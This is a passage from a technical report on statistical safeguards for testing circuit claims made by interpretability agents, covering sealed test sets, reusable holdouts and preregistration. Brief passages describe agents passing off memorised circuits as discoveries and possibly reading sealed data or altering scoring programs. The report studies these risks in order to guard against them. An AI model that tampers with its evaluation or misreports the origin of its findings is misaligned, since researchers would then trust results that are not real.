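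Passing a sealed faithfulness test shows that a circuit's faithfulness is high for the kinds of prompt and ablation tested, but not that the circuit is better than a slightly less faithful rival or that the agent has described its parts correctly. To check the agent's descriptions, the sealed test should also include predictions about individual interventions, like those in the example with 200 prompt pairs.

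### How a seal can fail

Sealing a test set is of limited use if the language model behind the agent learned the answer in training. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 can both recall the published IOI circuit. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Claude listed the circuit's heads by layer and number when given only the circuit's name and one example sentence. When Claude analysed the same circuit as an agent, its output never mentioned recognising the task. Most of its explanations also used different terms from the original paper, so a researcher who read only those explanations could easily have mistaken them for discoveries.

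A model can also guess well without remembering anything. When asked about a circuit that tracks which object is in which box, Claude said every time that it didn't know the published results, but it then often described a mechanism broadly like the published one.

In the noise experiment mentioned earlier, the agent's accuracy fell sharply once more than 70% of the tool output was shuffled, so it must have used the evidence at least in part. Its accuracy held steady at lower shares, perhaps because it filled the gaps from memory or because it could still detect the real pattern despite the noise. For example, if a head gives 0.87 of its attention to the recipient's name and the output is 60% shuffled, about 0.35 stays on the name and 0.52 lands on a random word. The random word gets more attention in a single output, but only the recipient's name keeps recurring across ten prompts.

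The effect of recall on a sealed test depends on what the model has memorized. If it has memorized a published claim, the sealed score is still a fair measure of that claim, because a claim's accuracy doesn't depend on its source, but the score isn't evidence that the agent can discover circuits. If the model has seen the test prompts together with their results, the score itself may be inflated. Published templates fall between these two cases, because the human researchers shaped their claim around those sentences.

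One precaution is to have the same agent also write a claim from the task description alone, before it runs any experiments, and to score both this claim and its later one when the sealed test set is opened. The difference between the scores shows what the experiments added. Another precaution is to choose circuits that no one has published. Khan and colleagues left two available indirect object identification (IOI) tasks out of their benchmark for this reason.

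An agent may also find a way to read the sealed data or alter the scoring program, so the researcher has to block that access technically, not just forbid it. Sending the data to a commercial model can expose it too, even in normal use. ARC Prize, which runs a series of reasoning benchmarks, classes its tasks as only "semi-private" if it has to send them to other companies' models for testing. Circuit researchers can often avoid this because the sealed prompts go to the model under study, not to the agent, and they can usually run that model on their own computers. If the claim is written in ordinary language and another language model has to turn it into predictions, that model also receives the prompts and should run locally too.

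Finally, each failed opening leaks information to the next attempt. Suppose the researcher lets an agent test up to five claims in a row and wants all the scores to be within five points of the truth, with 95% confidence. The union bound gives the amount of data that would guarantee this:

| How the researcher tests five claims in a row | Pairs needed in total |
|---|---|
| One set; the agent learns only "fail" and stops at the first pass | 1,060 |
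| A new set for each claim; the agent learns every score | 5,300 |
| One set for all five; the agent learns every score | 7,900 |

Reusing one test set takes modestly more data if the agent learns only "fail", because that leaves its list of claims fixed, as explained earlier. If the agent learns exact scores, reusing one set takes more data than drawing five new ones. That larger requirement covers every claim the agent might have made after any combination of scores, so a real agent would probably overfit less than it allows for. But a researcher who wants to return scores gets a stronger guarantee from less data by replacing the set each time.

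A test set used by one agent is also no longer sealed for a second agent if the second agent can read the first one's results, or if a researcher reads them and adjusts the second agent's instructions.

### MIB's private test sets

MIB, the benchmark for interpretability methods, has private test sets. Arad and colleagues explain that to be scored on them, a team uploads its circuits to a public repository and submits the link, and the organisers' program adds the circuits to a queue. The team never needs to see the private prompts.

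For each model and task, the team submits either nine circuits, which may keep from 0.1% to 50% of the model, or one list of importance scores, from which the program builds all nine. The final score combines the faithfulness of the nine circuits, so a team can't report only the size that did best. The organisers also fix in advance which altered prompt goes with each original, so nobody can choose the pairs after seeing the results.

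The size of the private sets varies widely. The last column below gives the 95% margin that Hoeffding's inequality would allow for a score based on right and wrong predictions. (Faithfulness has no fixed upper limit, so the inequality doesn't apply to it directly.)

| Task | Training | Validation | Private test | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 4.3 |
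| Addition | 34,400 | 4,920 | 1,000 | 4.3 |
| Multiple-choice questions about colours | 110 | 50 | 50 | 19.2 |
| School science questions, easy | 2,251 | 570 | 1,188 | 3.9 |
| School science questions, hard | 1,119 | 299 | 586 | 5.6 |

With 50 colour questions, only very large differences between claims would be reliable. The other sets are large enough for one claim each if their prompts are reasonably independent.

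In this report's terms, MIB's private sets are hidden but not sealed. The leaderboard remains open, so a team can see its score, change its method and submit again, which makes the new submission an adaptive query. This was probably harmless in the 2025 circuit competition, with three teams. It could matter a great deal if an automated agent submitted a new circuit every few minutes, and the organisers would then have to limit the number of submissions or the detail of the scores.

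MIB also tests only part of a circuit claim. An uploaded circuit lists components and connections but not what each one does. A second track comes closer to testing this, because teams say where the model stores a particular concept and the program checks whether changing the activations there alters the answer as expected.

### New prompts for every test

A researcher doesn't need to keep a test set hidden if they can make a new one whenever the agent has a claim to test. For tasks like IOI, a short program can combine names, places, objects and templates into far more prompts than anyone will need. Scoring a claim on 740 new pairs takes a few thousand short runs of GPT-2 small, which is a trivial amount of computing.

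If each score comes from 200 new pairs, the agent can't accumulate lucky gains the way it did when neutral edits took its score from 141 to 150. A lucky edit has no advantage in the next test, so the scores keep returning to an average of 140. The harbour exception would fail too, because it matched three unlucky pairs that won't be in the next set.

Bayat Makou found that a circuit's scores can be very stable on fresh prompts when nobody has tuned it against the old ones. Bayat Makou tested each circuit on held-out prompts from its own batch and on prompts from other batches, which used newly drawn words of similar frequency. For each model, average accuracy on the other batches was between 99% and 102% of accuracy on the original batch. If an agent's circuit lost five or ten points in the same comparison, adaptive overfitting would be a likely explanation.

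New prompts don't remove the advantage of trying many times. Each score is unbiased, but if the agent tests 20 claims with a true rate of 70% on 200 new pairs each, there is about a 76% chance that at least one reaches a pass mark of 75%. After a pass, the researcher should draw one more set and report only the score on that set. A claim with a true rate of 70% passes twice in a row about once in 200 attempts, and its second score will be 70% on average. To compare a revised claim with the original, the researcher should score both on the same new set, so that differences between sets don't affect the result.

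The researcher should choose the prompt generator's random seed after freezing the claim, because an agent that knows the generator and the seed can produce the test prompts itself. Every test set from a generator with 10 templates also uses the same 10 templates. After many tests, an agent may have a claim that is right about those sentences and wrong about others, and putting new names into the same templates will never reveal the error. The researcher should therefore keep some templates out of the generator until the final test.

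The two approaches work well together. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 final evaluation question* describes a 2026 contest that scores entries on small neural networks with random weights. During the first phase, the contest uses 50 public networks and 50 private ones, and the organisers compare the two scores to look for overfitting. Each team then picks at most two entries, which the organisers run again on newly generated networks. The two-entry limit means teams gain little from picking a lucky entry, and the new networks remove any gain from fitting the old ones.

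Some circuit claims concern data that no program can generate. If a model shows a certain behaviour in one in 10,000 real conversations, a researcher would have to search about 7.4 million conversations to find 740 examples. Prompts written to provoke the behaviour are easier to get, but the model may process them differently. Other claims depend on human judgement, such as whether a sentence is sarcastic. If three people label each example, every new set of 740 requires more than 2,000 judgements.

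Fresh test data is hardest to get for claims about training. To test when a circuit forms, researchers need checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), and the developer may have kept only 20. New prompts add little, because results from the same checkpoint are correlated, as are results from the same template. If that correlation is 0.1, 20 checkpoints provide at most the equivalent of 200 independent tests, however many prompts are used, and the only way to get more is to train the model again. An agent studying such a question will probably have to query the same data more than once.

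## Reusable holdouts that limit what each answer reveals

An agent that has to query the same data repeatedly can do so more safely through a reusable holdout, a program that tests each claim on the holdout set but returns only part of the result. The agent can fit its claims to the 200 pairs only by using what it learns about them from the answers, so when each answer reveals less, the researcher can allow more queries before the scores become unreliable.

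### The price of each bit

Dwork and colleagues turn this principle into a bound by counting the claims that the answers could lead to. If the answers fit into b bits, there are at most 2ᵇ such claims. The union bound covers them all, and for a score made up of right and wrong predictions it gives a 95% margin of

ε = √((b ln 2 + ln 40) / 2n)

With 200 pairs and no earlier answers, the margin is 9.6 points, as before. If the agent has received ten bits from earlier answers, the margin grows to 16 points. To keep it at five points, the researcher needs about 740 pairs, plus another 139 for every bit the agent has received.

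*VERSE* (2026), which describes a system that rewrites the software around a language-model agent, sets out how much different kinds of feedback can reveal. Its formulas give these figures for 200 pairs:

| Feedback after each test | Bits, at most | Extra pairs needed for a five-point margin |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Whether the claim beat the best so far | 1 | 139 |
| A score from 0 to 200 | 7.7 | 1,060 |
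| A list of the pairs whose outcome changed | 317 | 44,000 |

The last column assumes that the answer keeps the same format as the holdout set grows. The list loosens the bound so much because each of the 200 outcomes can improve, worsen or stay the same. The bound depends on how many different answers are possible, even if the agent only glances at the one it gets.

### Differential privacy and max-information

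The program can add random noise to its answers instead of shortening them. The theory comes from differential privacy, which computer scientists developed for publishing statistics about people without exposing any one person's data. An algorithm is differentially private if replacing a single record changes the probability of any output by no more than a fixed factor.

Here the records are prompt pairs. Replacing one of the 200 moves a score by at most half a point. If the program adds noise from a Laplace distribution with a typical size of five points, the replacement makes any given answer at most 10.5% more likely. The agent therefore learns very little about any single pair from the answer, and it can't tune its claim to pairs it knows almost nothing about. Further analysis of the answers doesn't weaken this protection. Each new query does, but by an amount the researcher can calculate,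 even if the agent chooses its queries adaptively.

Dwork and colleagues introduced max-information to measure short answers and noisy answers on the same scale. Answers carry at most k bits of max-information if seeing them never makes any possible holdout set more than 2ᵏ times as likely as it was before. A misleading result is then at most 2ᵏ times as likely as on fresh data. The amounts from successive queries add up, so a researcher can return a noisy score for one claim and a bare yes or no for the next.

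Short answers and private answers protect the data in different ways. The answer to "Was the prediction for pair 17 right?" is only one bit long, but it exposes pair 17 completely, which differential privacy forbids. A noisy score printed to 50 decimal places is long but still private. By the formula of Dwork and colleagues, the noisy score described above counts as about 4 bits, with a 5% chance that the bound fails, while the exact score counts as 7.7 bits.

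### Thresholdout

Thresholdout uses noise, but it also avoids consulting the holdout set more than necessary. The researcher chooses a threshold, a noise level and a budget, and the program then handles each claim as follows:

1. Compute the claim's score on the discovery set and on the holdout set.
2. If the two scores differ by less than the threshold, return the discovery score.
3. Otherwise, return the holdout score with some noise added, and reduce the budget by one.
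4. When the budget reaches zero, stop answering.

The program also adds noise to the threshold. Without this noise, an agent could submit claims with slightly different discovery scores and work out the exact holdout score from the discovery score at which the answer changes.

Suppose the threshold is ten points, the budget is five, and there is no noise. The agent's first claim scores 74% on the discovery set and 70.5% on the holdout set, so the program returns 74%. The agent already knew that figure, so it learns only that the holdout score is within ten points of it. It then adds exceptions to the claim until the discovery score reaches 86%, while the holdout score is 70%. The gap is now 16 points, so the program returns 70% and the budget falls to four. If an edit gets three more holdout predictions right by luck, the answers usually don't reveal it, so the agent can't collect such edits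 one by one. If it instead collects edits that help by luck on the discovery set, the gap grows until it exceeds the threshold and the program returns the holdout score.

Dwork and colleagues repeated their pure-noise simulation using Thresholdout with a threshold of 0.04. The reported accuracy had been over 63% in the original simulation. With Thresholdout, the analyst no longer overfitted the holdout set, and the reported accuracy was valid to within about four points. This is probably because chance differences between the training and holdout correlations were only about 0.014, well below the threshold, so Thresholdout mostly returned the training values. The analyst therefore chose variables with almost no information from the holdout set, which was still nearly fresh for testing the finished classifier.

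A mechanism that blocked every discovery would also prevent overfitting, so the second simulation included 20 variables with a real but weak connection to the label. The analyst still found a good classifier with Thresholdout.

The proven guarantee requires far more data than the simulation. For 50 queries, a budget of five, an error of at most ten points and 95% confidence, the theorem requires about 6.4 million pairs. The noise must be small enough to keep the answers useful but large enough to hide any one pair, and the proof sets it at 0.013 points. In a set of 200, one pair moves the score by 0.5 points, about 40 times as much, so this noise would be too small to hide it. Under the same proof, hiding single pairs in a set that small would require noise of at least 50 points.

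Dwork and colleagues say the values in their proof are not meant for direct use. Their simulation used only 10,000 holdout examples and far weaker settings than the proof's, which were enough to prevent overfitting by the particular analyst they simulated. But copying the four-point threshold to a set of 200 pairs would be a mistake. If the discovery set also has 200 pairs, even a claim chosen without looking at either set would show a gap of more than four points nearly 40% of the time, so a budget of five would last about 13 queries.

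### SparseValidate

SparseValidate, from the same paper, answers only yes or no. The researcher limits both the total number of questions and the number of "yes" answers, where "yes" means something is wrong. For the 200 pairs, a question might be "Is the holdout score at least ten points below the discovery score?"

The second limit saves a lot of data because a long run of "no" answers reveals little. With 50 questions and at most five alarms, the agent could reach about 2.4 million different claims, compared with about 10¹⁵ if alarms were unlimited. The 95% margin on 200 pairs is 21 points with the limit and 31 without it. A five-point margin with the limit would take about 3,700 pairs.

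The limit should apply to whichever answer is rarer. If most of an agent's claims fail a fixed pass mark, the researcher should limit the number of passes. The extreme case is the rule discussed earlier of stopping at the first pass.

The question can be about something other than an average score. Dwork and colleagues suggest rerunning a selection procedure on the holdout set and checking whether it picks mostly the same variables. A circuit researcher could rerun the discovery method on the holdout prompts and ask whether the new circuit shares at least 80% of its heads with the claimed one. SparseValidate doesn't give the agent the correct score. Dwork and colleagues suggest keeping a separate dataset for finding it, since including scores would make each answer reveal more about the holdout set.

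### The Ladder

An agent looking for its best claim doesn't need an accurate score for every failed one. Blum and Hardt based the Ladder on this observation. The Ladder stores the best score it has released so far. If a new claim beats that score by more than a fixed step, the Ladder releases the new score, rounded to a multiple of the step. Otherwise it repeats the old score.

With a step of 2.5 points, our agent's first claim (141 right, or 70.5%) gets the reply 70%. The agent adds a head and reaches 144. This is 72%, less than 2.5 points above 70%, so the reply is again 70%. It removes a different head and falls to 139, and the reply is still 70%. The agent can't tell which of these edits helped. Only a claim with at least 146 right answers would change the reply.

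This makes it harder to collect lucky edits. An edit that changes nine predictions at random raises the exact score half the time, but it gains the necessary five predictions only 9% of the time. The agent would still get from 141 to 151 after about 22 attempts, compared with seven or eight to reach 150 when it sees exact scores. With a step of five points, no single edit of this size could count as an improvement. Blum and Hardt also offer a version that sets the step automatically and requires a gain of more than one standard error. For an edit that changes nine predictions, that means a gain of more than three, so about 9% of neutral edits would again pass. They call this rule a heuristic because it doesn't correct for repeated testing.

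The guarantee for the fixed-step version covers only the best claim so far, which is how the Ladder avoids the limit of roughly n² queries on programs that must answer every query accurately. Its error grows only with a power of the logarithm of the number of claims. For an error of ten points, the theorem requires about 32,000 pairs if the agent tests 50 claims and about 68,000 if it tests a million.

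In the simulated competition with random labels, the version of the Ladder that sets its own step size showed only a small bias, even though Blum and Hardt had adapted the attack to it. Each new record makes the next one harder to reach, so 50 random claims will set only four or five records on average. Blum and Hardt also replayed 1,785 submissions to a real Kaggle competition about photo quality. The Ladder changed only a few places in the top ten, and the differences were not statistically significant. Little overfitting had occurred in that competition, so the result shows that the Ladder does little harm to a sound ranking, but not that it can correct an overfitted one.

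### One bit per claim

Bertran and colleagues removed the score altogether. Their version tells the agent only whether each claim beat the best so far, and it stops after a fixed number of queries T or a fixed number of improvements K. The first claim always counts as an improvement. By the time of improvement number j, the only thing the agent has learned from the holdout set is which of the other T − 1 queries brought the remaining j − 1 improvements. If N is the number of ways to choose them, the margin for that improvement is

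ε = √(ln(2NK / 0.05) / 2n)

where the 5% risk is shared equally among the K improvements. With T = 50 and K = 7, the values they used in their experiments, this gives:

| Improvement | Possible histories (N) | Margin with 200 pairs (points) | Pairs needed for a five-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 11.9 | 1,127 |
| 2nd | 49 | 15.4 | 1,905 |
| 4th | 18,424 | 19.7 | 3,091 |
| 7th | 13,983,816 | 23.5 | 4,418 |

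If the seventh improvement scores 76% on 200 pairs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 52% to over 99%. The researcher must fix both limits before the run, because choosing them afterwards to get a narrow margin would invalidate the bound. A more exact formula narrows the margin, mainly for very accurate claims. It roughly halved the margin on CIFAR-10 for a classifier that was right about 94% of the time, but would narrow it by only about 8% for a claim that is right 70% of the time.

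The one-bit ladder has no minimum step, so it does not stop an agent from collecting lucky edits. It still returns "improved" or "not improved", which is all the agent needed to climb from 141 to 150. After the first claim, the agent can keep six more edits, with an average gain of about 2.5 predictions each, and reach roughly 156 without any real progress. This inflates the score by more than seven points, well within the proven margin of 23.5. The mechanism limits the damage by ending the run after seven improvements. A larger set also shrinks the gains. With 4,418 pairs, six kept edits of the same relative size would add only about 1.5 points.

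*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) offers a stricter rule called REUSE for agents that repeatedly modify themselves. REUSE also returns only a decision, but it accepts a change only if the improvement over the current version is statistically significant. The test uses only the examples on which the two versions differ, and calculates how likely coin tosses would be to favour the new version at least as often. REUSE divides a total error risk of, say, 5% among all the comparisons that any history of decisions could lead to, so the test becomes stricter as the search continues.

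With the 200 pairs and one candidate per round, REUSE would accept a first-round edit that changes nine predictions only if all nine changes were for the better. In round 20, after three accepted edits, an edit would have to change at least 29 predictions, all for the better. The rule would reject almost all neutral edits, but also almost all small real improvements. It is less restrictive with the 2,000 or 10,000 examples that Sun and colleagues used. They had a language model spend 200 rounds modifying a program that predicts forest types. Up to 20.7% of the edits that the comparison methods accepted were false improvements. REUSE accepted no false improvements, and its final programs were within 0.04 percentage points of the best competitor's.

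### What the guarantees cost

The next table compares the mechanisms on the same task. An agent tests 50 claims, choosing each one based on earlier answers, and the researcher wants an error of at most ten points with 95% confidence.

| How the researcher answers | Claims covered by the guarantee | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail, stopping at the first pass | All | 380 |
| SparseValidate with at most five alarms | All | 920 |
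| One-bit ladder with at most seven improvements | Each new best | 1,100 |
| Exact scores, with a new set for every claim | All | 19,000 |
| Exact scores, all from one set | All | 25,000 |
| The Ladder, with rounded scores | The best so far | 32,000 |
| Thresholdout with a budget of five | All, until the budget runs out | 6.4 million |

Mechanisms that return only yes or no need far fewer pairs than those that return a score. Thresholdout and the Ladder need more pairs here than using a new set for every claim, but their requirements grow more slowly as claims are added. Few circuit studies will need a million queries, but for that many claims new sets would take about 875 million pairs in total, and Thresholdout would take about 14 million if the discovery score misled the agent no more than five times.

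Rogers and colleagues found that worst-case guarantees in general also often fail to beat splitting the data into one fresh piece per query. They derived a tighter bound for Thresholdout, but it still requires about 250,000 pairs for the job in the table, even with the best choice of noise and an impractical threshold of zero. The true requirement may be far lower, because the strongest attack they could devise against Thresholdout caused much less error in their experiments than the bound allows.

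Their own method, Guess and Check, uses this difference. The researcher uses any method to guess a score and a margin from one part of the data. The program then checks the guess against a holdout set. If the guess is close enough to the holdout score, the program releases the guess. If not, it releases a rounded holdout score, and every later check becomes stricter. So the more often an agent overfits, the wider its margins become.

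In simulations of up to 40,000 queries, Guess and Check answered about 100 times as many as the best worst-case bounds allowed, and it began to outperform splitting the data at around 2,000 examples. In one run with 30,000 examples, only four of the 40,000 checks failed. Most of the queries were random, and the adaptive ones came at increasingly long intervals, so an agent that adapts at every step would probably use up the holdout's protection faster. A researcher with only 200 pairs would gain nothing, but 2,000 pairs is realistic for tasks like IOI.

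### Faithfulness scores and shared templates

These mechanisms all come from research on statistical queries and classifiers, and several of their assumptions fail for circuit claims. Thresholdout and the margins above assume that the score is an average over examples, each scored between 0 and 1. Accuracy fits this assumption, but faithfulness is an unbounded ratio. A single prompt with an extreme logit difference can change it greatly, and because that change has no upper limit, no fixed amount of noise can always hide it.

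A researcher could put faithfulness into the right form by measuring the full and the ablated model once on the discovery set, treating those two values as constants, and capping the logit difference on each holdout prompt. If the cap allows differences from −10 to 10 and the full model's advantage over the ablated one is 3.5, each prompt's contribution has a range of about 5.7 instead of 1, so the same margin takes about 33 times as many prompts. Asking a yes-or-no question about each pair, such as whether the circuit chooses the same name as the full model, usually takes fewer prompts.

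SparseValidate can test faithfulness directly, because it allows any method of reaching a yes or no. But the researcher needs to know how often a fixed claim with low faithfulness would pass by luck. With 2.4 million possible claims and a total risk of 5%, that chance has to be below about one in 50 million for each claim. Resampling a few hundred prompts can't establish a probability that small.

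The second problem is that pairs share templates, so the 200 pairs in the earlier example count as only about 69 independent ones. Using 69 in the one-bit formula gives margins of roughly 20 points at the first improvement and 40 at the seventh. The counting argument still holds because it makes no assumption about how the data arose, so only the error for a single fixed claim needs correcting.

If the pairs may depend on each other in any way, the bound for the noisy score rises from about 4 bits to 29, more than the 7.7 bits of the exact score. The researcher could instead treat each template as one record and add enough noise to hide all of it. With 20 pairs per template, replacing one template can move the score by ten points, so the noise would have to grow 20-fold, from five points to 100. For small sets of templated prompts, short answers are clearly better than noisy ones.

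### Several criteria and several agents

Researchers usually judge a circuit by several criteria, such as its faithfulness, its number of components and how accurately it predicts the effects of interventions. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, show that using several criteria can undo the Ladder's protection. A claim changes the Ladder's feedback only if it sets a new record, but each way of weighting the criteria has its own record, so many more claims can set one than under a single ranking. In the worst case, the amount of data needed grows exponentially with the number of criteria. For a fixed error, tracking the best of k claims becomes about as hard as answering k adaptive queries once the number of criteria is proportional to log k.

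They also attacked copies of four language-model benchmarks that each combine five to ten criteria. The attacker submitted random rules for choosing between two models, then combined the rules by majority vote. For each benchmark, they reported the gap between scores on the reused and unseen data that only a tenth of the trials exceeded. This gap averaged 4.1 points when the feedback showed only new records in the overall score, and 8.4 points when it showed the full profile of every entry that no earlier entry had beaten on all criteria. With the fuller feedback, the attacker came first on the reused data but not on the unseen data in 95% of trials. These were deliberate attacks with thousands of submissions, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development has the same problem. A circuit researcher can avoid the problem by fixing one weighting of the criteria before the run,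 since the case then reduces to a single ranking.

Running several agents at once also uses up the protection. *The Ladder* assumes that each competitor has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the sample needed for a given error grows in proportion to the number of accounts. For circuits, the cost depends on whether the agents can learn from each other's answers. Suppose ten agents each test 50 claims with the one-bit ladder, and the researcher wants a five-point margin:

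- If each agent has its own ladder and never learns the others' answers, about 4,900 pairs are enough, even if the researcher picks the best final claim.
- If all ten share one ladder, with 500 queries and seven improvements in total, they need about 7,300.
- If each has its own ladder but they all read a common log, they need about 35,000.

A shared log stops agents from repeating failed ideas, but it also gives every agent the combined information from up to 70 improvements. The researcher should keep the holdout answers out of the log or have all the agents share one ladder.

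### Repairing a claim after a bare "fail"

The mechanisms that need the least data withhold details that an agent would use to fix its claim. The machine-learning agents mentioned earlier did as well with one bit per query as with full scores, but they were mostly choosing between strategies with large effects. An interpretability agent that has to distinguish a backup head from a main one may depend more on the details.

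How much the agent loses depends on where the holdout pairs come from. If they come from the same source as the discovery set, the discovery set should contain the same kinds of failure. A claim that is right 70% of the time will be wrong on about 30% of new discovery prompts, and the agent can study those failures in full detail. If the claim does well on the discovery set but fails on the holdout set, the agent has probably overfitted to the discovery set and should generate more discovery data or simplify the claim.

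A bare "fail" helps the agent much less if the researcher has held out whole templates. The claim may fail on those templates because the model treats a certain sentence structure differently, and the discovery set may contain no sentences with that structure. The agent could then search for a long time without seeing the failure.

In that case it is better to show the agent some of the data in full than to reveal a little about all of it. By the counting bound, releasing a list of changed outcomes for 200 pairs requires about 44,000 extra pairs. Showing the agent those 200 pairs in full, moving them to the discovery set and writing replacements requires only 200 new pairs. If the data can't be replaced, the researcher can divide them at the start. With a fixed collection of 2,000 independent examples, putting them all behind the one-bit ladder gives a margin of 7.4 points at the seventh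 improvement. If the researcher sets aside 500 of them for diagnosis, the margin on the remaining 1,500 widens to 8.6 points, but the agent can study those 500 in full.

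## Preregistered predictions and complete records of runs

Sealed sets and reusable holdouts limit what an agent learns before the final test, but they don't determine how that test is scored. If the agent chooses the scoring method after seeing the results, it can turn a failure into a pass without changing its claim. Preregistration prevents this by requiring the agent or the researcher to file a dated, unalterable record of the predictions and the analysis before the test. The record fixes the metric, the ablation method, the rule for excluding prompts, the pass mark and the stopping rule.

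Even a small choice made after seeing the results can raise a score. Suppose an agent makes 141 correct predictions out of 200 on a sealed test. It then reads the 59 failures and excludes 12 that have some oddity, such as a rare name or an unnatural verb. The score rises from 70.5% to 75% (141 out of 188). Each exclusion may sound reasonable, but the agent never looked for oddities among the successes. The choice of metric can change a score far more, as Bayat Makou's lenient test of circuits showed.

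The stopping rule matters too. If the agent checks the score after 100 pairs as well as after 200, and stops when it has reached 75%, a claim with a true rate of 70% passes about 18% of the time instead of 7%. The simplest remedy is to fix the number of pairs. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) offers a more flexible one, with margins of error that hold at every point during the test, so the researcher can check the score after every pair and stop as soon as the answer is clear. Asiaee tried two versions on IOI circuits in GPT-2 small and on networks that read handwritten digits. The version that adapts to how much the scores vary reduced the amount of testing needed to reach a conclusion 10- to 30-fold.

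Some tests will leave a claim undecided. According to *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026), a small pilot can predict how much testing a claim about a mechanism will need, so researchers can register that amount along with the claim, as in clinical trials. But the share of claims left undecided shrinks only with the square root of the amount of testing, so halving that share takes four times as much testing. Researchers should therefore also register what they will report if a claim is still undecided when the planned testing ends.

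### A registration for the 200 pairs

Suppose an agent has studied how a model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". It claims that three attention heads pass the rest of the model the position where the repeated name first appeared, but not the name itself. The model's logit for Mary is normally about 3.5 higher than its logit for John. The numbers below are invented, and the names stand for whichever names a pair contains.

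| Intervention | Pairs | Predicted answer | Predicted average change in the logit difference | Result that would refute the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch the three heads from a prompt that begins "When John and Mary" | 80 | Flips to John | Falls by at least 4 | Fewer than 60 flips, or a smaller fall |
| Patch the three heads from a prompt with Peter in place of John | 60 | Stays Mary | Less than 1 either way | Fewer than 54 stay, or a larger change |
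| Patch three random heads from the same layers, using the first kind of prompt | 60 | Stays Mary | Less than 0.5 either way | Fewer than 54 stay, or a larger change |

The rest of the registration settles the choices that the agent could otherwise make later:

- Claim: the list of heads, and the hash (a digital fingerprint) of a program that outputs a prediction for every pair.
- Data: 200 pairs, each from a different template, with a random seed that the researcher draws after filing the registration.
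- Method: patch the heads' output at the last token and change nothing else.
- Exclusions: drop a pair only if the unmodified model gives the wrong answer, and replace it with the next pair from the generator.
- Stopping: run all 200 pairs once. If the program crashes, fix it, rerun the same pairs and report the crash.
- Verdict: the claim passes only if all three rows pass.
- History: every earlier claim that this agent or any copy of it tested, with the results.

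The predictions include sizes because a rival claim can predict the same answer. If the heads pass on the name instead of the position, patching from the Peter prompt should suppress Peter instead of John, and the logit difference should fall towards zero. The model might still choose Mary by a small margin, in which case a test that recorded only the answer would not distinguish the two claims.

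Each row also needs its own pass mark. A claim that correctly predicted only 32 of the 80 flips but all 120 of the other pairs would score 152 out of 200 and pass an overall mark of 75%, although its central prediction had failed. But results from the smaller rows are less precise. A claim with a true flip rate of 70% would reach 60 out of 80 about one time in five, so a researcher who wants as much protection against lucky passes as 200 pairs provide needs 200 in the first row alone.

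### What someone could predict without the explanation

A correct prediction supports a claim only to the extent that people would have got it wrong without knowing the claim. In this registration, someone who knew nothing about the circuit would get 120 of 200 pairs right by always predicting "no flip".

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, made this kind of comparison with a system called CHIVE. It explains unexpected behaviour by editing the model's prompt, not its activations. It works in four steps:

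1. Run the model on a set of prompts and collect 30 responses to each.
2. Have a language model read the responses and flag surprising behaviour.
3. Have an agent run 5 to 15 experiments on each behaviour. Each experiment edits the prompt and measures how much more or less often the behaviour occurs.
4. Have a separate judge score how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

In one case, the model Gemma made a coding error, and the agent attributed it to misleading parameter names in the function. This explanation predicts that renaming the parameters would prevent the error. Karvonen and colleagues use only the measured results of such edits, because many of the written explanations are probably incomplete or partly wrong.

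They then used these results to test three interpretability tools that read a model's activations. A predictor (Claude Opus 4.8 in the main experiments) was given a transcript and a proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. None of the predictors that could also query one of the tools did better than one that had only read the transcript. The tools' output usually included descriptions of both the behaviour and the relevant feature of the prompt, but almost never a statement that one caused the other.

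A predictor with a tool might have looked impressive without the transcript-only comparison. Researchers can check a circuit claim in the same way, by giving the claim to one copy of a language model but not to another, and having both predict the 200 results. They should register both sets of predictions before the test. The difference between the scores measures how much the claim improves the predictions, but it doesn't show whether the agent discovered the claim or remembered it.

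### Predict, intervene, validate

Bugaud, in *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, turns preregistration into a procedure for interpretability research:

1. Predict. Derive a prediction that could fail, and register the rule that makes it (the "certificate") before anyone generates the test data. Then test it blind on models that played no part in forming it.
2. Intervene. Change the network's weights or hold parts of its activity fixed, with proper controls, and check whether larger changes have larger effects.
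3. Validate. Test whether the claim itself holds in new conditions, without adjusting any settings.

Bugaud applied this to Elman networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and carry an internal state forward. The claim concerned dimensions of that state that don't vary with the input. On 300 new models, the certificate ranked a random positive case above a random negative one 97% of the time. At the preregistered cut-off, 97.8% of its positive predictions were right, and it found 92.0% of the positive cases. Altering the weights broke the mechanism in all 393 trials, and the claim held in all 160 tests at 12.5 times the original scale.

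Thirteen of the 15 candidate hypotheses failed their registered thresholds. This may be the most useful number for readers, because it shows that the procedure can reject a claim and how many hypotheses were tested to get the two that passed. If all 15 had been false and each had a 5% chance of passing, two or more would have passed about 17% of the time. A reader told only about the two that passed couldn't calculate this. The other results make luck an unlikely explanation here, but they concern one mechanism in a simple kind of network.

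Bugaud designed the procedure for claims about a population of models. For a claim about particular heads in one model, an agent can follow the same steps using new prompt pairs instead of new models.

Even a two-person laboratory or a hobbyist can preregister predictions. In 2026 one researcher published two predictions in a public code repository before training the small transformers that would test them. The hypothesis was that a transformer's residual stream contains a feature only if the model needs it to predict the next token. A model that finds paths through mazes needs its current position and its goal, but not the cell where it started, so its residual stream should not contain the starting cell. The researcher predicted that a probe, a small classifier trained to read the starting cell from the activations, would score at most 0.10 higher on the trained model than on an untrained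 one, but it scored 0.15 higher.

The researcher then added a second mechanism to the hypothesis. Attention might copy features of individual input tokens forward whether or not the model needs them, while features that the model has to compute should still be absent if they are useless. The next test used logs of web requests. The probe could read the size of the first request, as the revised hypothesis predicted. But it could also read a running count of large responses, which should have been absent under that hypothesis. The gap was 0.22 after controlling for position in the log, again above the registered limit of 0.10.

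The researcher reported both failures and kept only the narrower claim about copying. This is a small case, and the control for position came after the results. But without the public record, the researcher could easily have presented the narrower claim as the original hypothesis and the mazes as evidence for it.

### Settings of the agent itself

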